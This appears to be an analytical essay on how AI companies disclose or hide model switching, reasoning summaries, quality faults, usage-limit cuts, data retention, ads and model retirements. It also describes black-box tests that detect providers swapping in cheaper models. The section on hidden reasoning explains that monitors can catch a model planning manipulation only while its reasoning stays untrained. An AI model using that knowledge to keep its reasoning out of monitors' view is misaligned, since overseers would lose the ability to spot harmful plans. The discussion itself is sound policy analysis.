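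In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety system that moves individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", but users have to suspect a switch before they think of asking. According to OpenAI, by autumn 2026 the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer moved hard questions to a higher thinking level, but ChatGPT could still switch models for safety.

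ChatGPT also switches models when subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro messages, automatically continuing with GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In company accounts, administrators can redirect their colleagues' automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model (OpenAI), so an employer may know more than its staff about which model the staff are using.

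Claude's app now tells users when a safeguard moves a Fable conversation to an Opus model, and it labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything.

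### How the model reasoned

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it decided to show users only a summary of the reasoning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. The third works like this:

1. Monitors can catch a model planning to manipulate someone only if it writes its thoughts freely.
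2. OpenAI therefore must not train the reasoning to be polite or to follow its policies.
3. Untrained reasoning may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want to put in front of users.

This is a good argument against training the text to look nice, but a less convincing reason to hide it from a programmer who would happily accept rude or confused notes.

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning either. It returns a summary written by a different model, and on newer models the API leaves out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. Leaving it out lets the answer start sooner (Anthropic's *Thinking*). Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning to stop rivals from training on it, according to its *Preserved thinking*.

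In 2025, Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers. According to VentureBeat, Google said that summaries are cleaner in the consumer app, where very few people read the model's thoughts. Developers complained that they could no longer see where a program had gone wrong. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, a member of Google's team told developers that they had a good case and that raw thoughts could conceivably become "a critical requirement of all AI systems".

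OpenAI lets people see the raw reasoning of its open-weights gpt-oss models but not of the models it hosts (OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*). Readability therefore can't fully explain why it hides the hosted models' reasoning. Concern about rivals copying those models fits better, since rivals have less to learn from a weaker model that anyone can download.

API customers pay for a model's reasoning whether or not they can see it. Suppose Fable 5.2 writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. At $40 per million tokens, the customer pays $0.20, of which $0.18 is for text they can't read. They get a token count but can't check it against the text. OpenAI also bills for hidden reasoning, according to its *Reasoning models*.

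### Faults and quiet changes in quality

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three technical faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, then one of the company's main models. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, so users noticed it before the company understood the problem. Some suspected the company of lowering quality to save money. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but users had no way to check this.

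On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened ChatGPT's thinking time on the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also accidentally shortened it on Extended, the setting for people who want more thinking, and didn't restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the January change only in an entry dated 4 February. OpenAI said it made the deliberate cuts because users prefer faster answers. Shorter thinking also saves computing power, so users can't infer the motive from the change.

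Customers who suspect that a provider has swapped the model can test for it using only the text of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the API with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computers. For each prompt, a tester could collect 99 answers from the genuine copy and one from the API, then rank all 100 by how typical they are of the genuine model. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank. If the API's answers keep ranking near the top or keep ranking near the bottom, the provider is serving a different model, perhaps a compressed version that costs less to run.

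In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published.

Outsiders have no genuine copy of Claude or GPT-6, so they can't use this method on closed models. *KBF* (2026) instead treats a lab's official API as genuine and tests companies that relay access to it. The test builds a fingerprint from the boundary of what each model knows. Across 16 services from eight model families, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense, with no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. With only 16 checks, though, a test that wrongly accused honest companies 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

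A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on the fact that changing a model's settings shifts all of its answers a little, while an occasional swap leaves most answers alone and makes a few very unusual. If a provider swaps the model for 5% of requests, a tester needs about 60 queries for a 95% chance of getting at least one swapped answer.

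None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic secretly serves weaker models, since the tests are meant to detect dishonesty by other companies. Most of what outsiders know about quality changes at the labs comes from the labs' own admissions, so they may not know about changes the labs haven't admitted.

Users can check whether a service's accuracy has changed by keeping a list of questions with known answers and repeating it every few weeks. With a list of only 50 questions, a drop from 40 correct answers to 35 could easily be luck. Reliably telling 80% accuracy from 70% takes roughly 300 questions per test, if each test uses different questions. Businesses can run tests of that size more easily than individuals.

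### Limits, data and adverts

Users can see usage limits more easily than changes in quality, but companies can still announce changes to those limits obscurely. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI emailed some subscribers to its $200 monthly plan about a cut in their allowance for work tasks and coding. In its public release notes that day, it said only that allowances "are changing" and that affected users would get an email. The cut would have halved the allowance at the same monthly price, so a subscriber who used the full allowance would have paid twice as much per task. A month later, OpenAI cancelled the cut and restored the higher allowance to subscribers who had the lower one.

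In August 2025, Anthropic asked people on free and personal paid plans whether it could train models on their chats. If they agreed, it could keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. They all got a notice, but it had a large button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training. Someone in a hurry could easily have consented without meaning to. The change did not apply to business customers.

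When Anthropic later changed the rules for businesses, it negotiated with them. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for at least 30 days so that it could detect misuse spread over many requests. This was a problem for banks and other regulated firms whose contracts barred Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider globally important, on a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable without Anthropic keeping their data. *Covered Models* offers this exception only to businesses, so individual subscribers have to accept the 30 days or use another model.

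The old terms may have cost Anthropic sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the causes of the company's weak third quarter.

Before adverts appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT said. Paying users had already complained, in December 2025, that ChatGPT was suggesting apps in unrelated conversations, including one from the exercise company Peloton. OpenAI said that nobody had paid for the suggestions, but it admitted handling them badly and turned them off. A label for paid adverts would not have explained why ChatGPT suggested an exercise app in those conversations.

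Shopping features make commercial influence harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI added a button to some product listings that shows how clothes would look on the user. The company did not say in its announcement whether merchants pay for their place in the listings. Users can see the label on an advert, but they can't check whether money affected an unlabelled answer.

### When a model disappears

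OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had grown attached to the older model's conversational style, and others had built their work around it. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days' notice seems short for a model whose first removal had caused an outcry. OpenAI said business customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Programmers could still use it through the API. OpenAI has since given 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, an older reasoning model.

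These dates help only if the company keeps to them. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a Plus subscriber reported that the model had vanished before the date in OpenAI's documentation. This is a single report, and a fault in the app could explain it. Google had a similar problem with developers after its change to summaries, and promised in *Massive Regression* to give advance notice of any switch.

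OpenAI now tells users that losing a familiar model can be frustrating or disappointing, and points people who are struggling to crisis support (OpenAI). Longer notice before a model is removed would presumably help some of them too.

### Does visibility follow bargaining power?

| | Free users | Individual subscribers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in ordinary ChatGPT chats, October 2026 | Luna only | A choice that depends on the plan | A choice that administrators can restrict |
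| Notice before GPT-4o's final withdrawal | None in 2025, when they lost it | 15 days | 64 days for custom assistants |
| Fable conversations | Not included | Kept for at least 30 days | Not kept, for eligible customers |
| Anthropic's use of chats for training | Depends on a consumer setting | Depends on a consumer setting | Only with explicit permission |

Businesses clearly get better terms on data and more time to adapt. They can also get exact usage limits. OpenAI tells customers on its standard business plan that they can send its top models 15 messages a month, though some individual subscribers also get exact figures.

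Bargaining power is only one possible explanation for the better terms. Another is that a bank may be legally unable to let an outside company keep its records, whereas most individuals can use Fable under the ordinary rules. Small clinics have strict privacy duties but little money to spend, so whether Anthropic offers them the same exception would be better evidence of its motives than how it treats the largest banks.

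Individual users have some power too. Public complaints brought back GPT-4o and ended Fable's invisible limit within about a day. But people can only protest changes they notice. Large customers can negotiate terms beforehand, while individuals usually have to discover a problem first. OpenAI's accidental cut in thinking time, for example, lasted nearly four weeks.

### Which reasons a mission duty would leave in place

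With a stronger mission duty, labs would still have good reasons to withhold some things. Showing a model's raw reasoning could help a careless developer copy a dangerous model, and labs may need to keep that reasoning free of training pressure so that monitors can rely on it. Precise details of how a safeguard detects misuse could help attackers. Directors who considered only humanity's interests might accept all these reasons, and could even have approved Fable's invisible limit.

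Readability is a weaker reason for hiding a model's reasoning, because a lab can hide it by default and let users turn it on. OpenAI's mission-only rule should keep competitive advantage out of safety decisions, but the company could probably treat hiding the reasoning as an ordinary product decision. Anthropic's directors could weigh users' interests against stockholders' returns and still decide to show users less.

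None of the safety reasons justifies hiding a cut to a model's thinking time or a user's allowance, or the date a model will be retired. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing these things, and telling users takes little effort. Directors with a duty to the lab's mission would have no good excuse for keeping them secret, though product managers probably change most of these settings without asking the directors.
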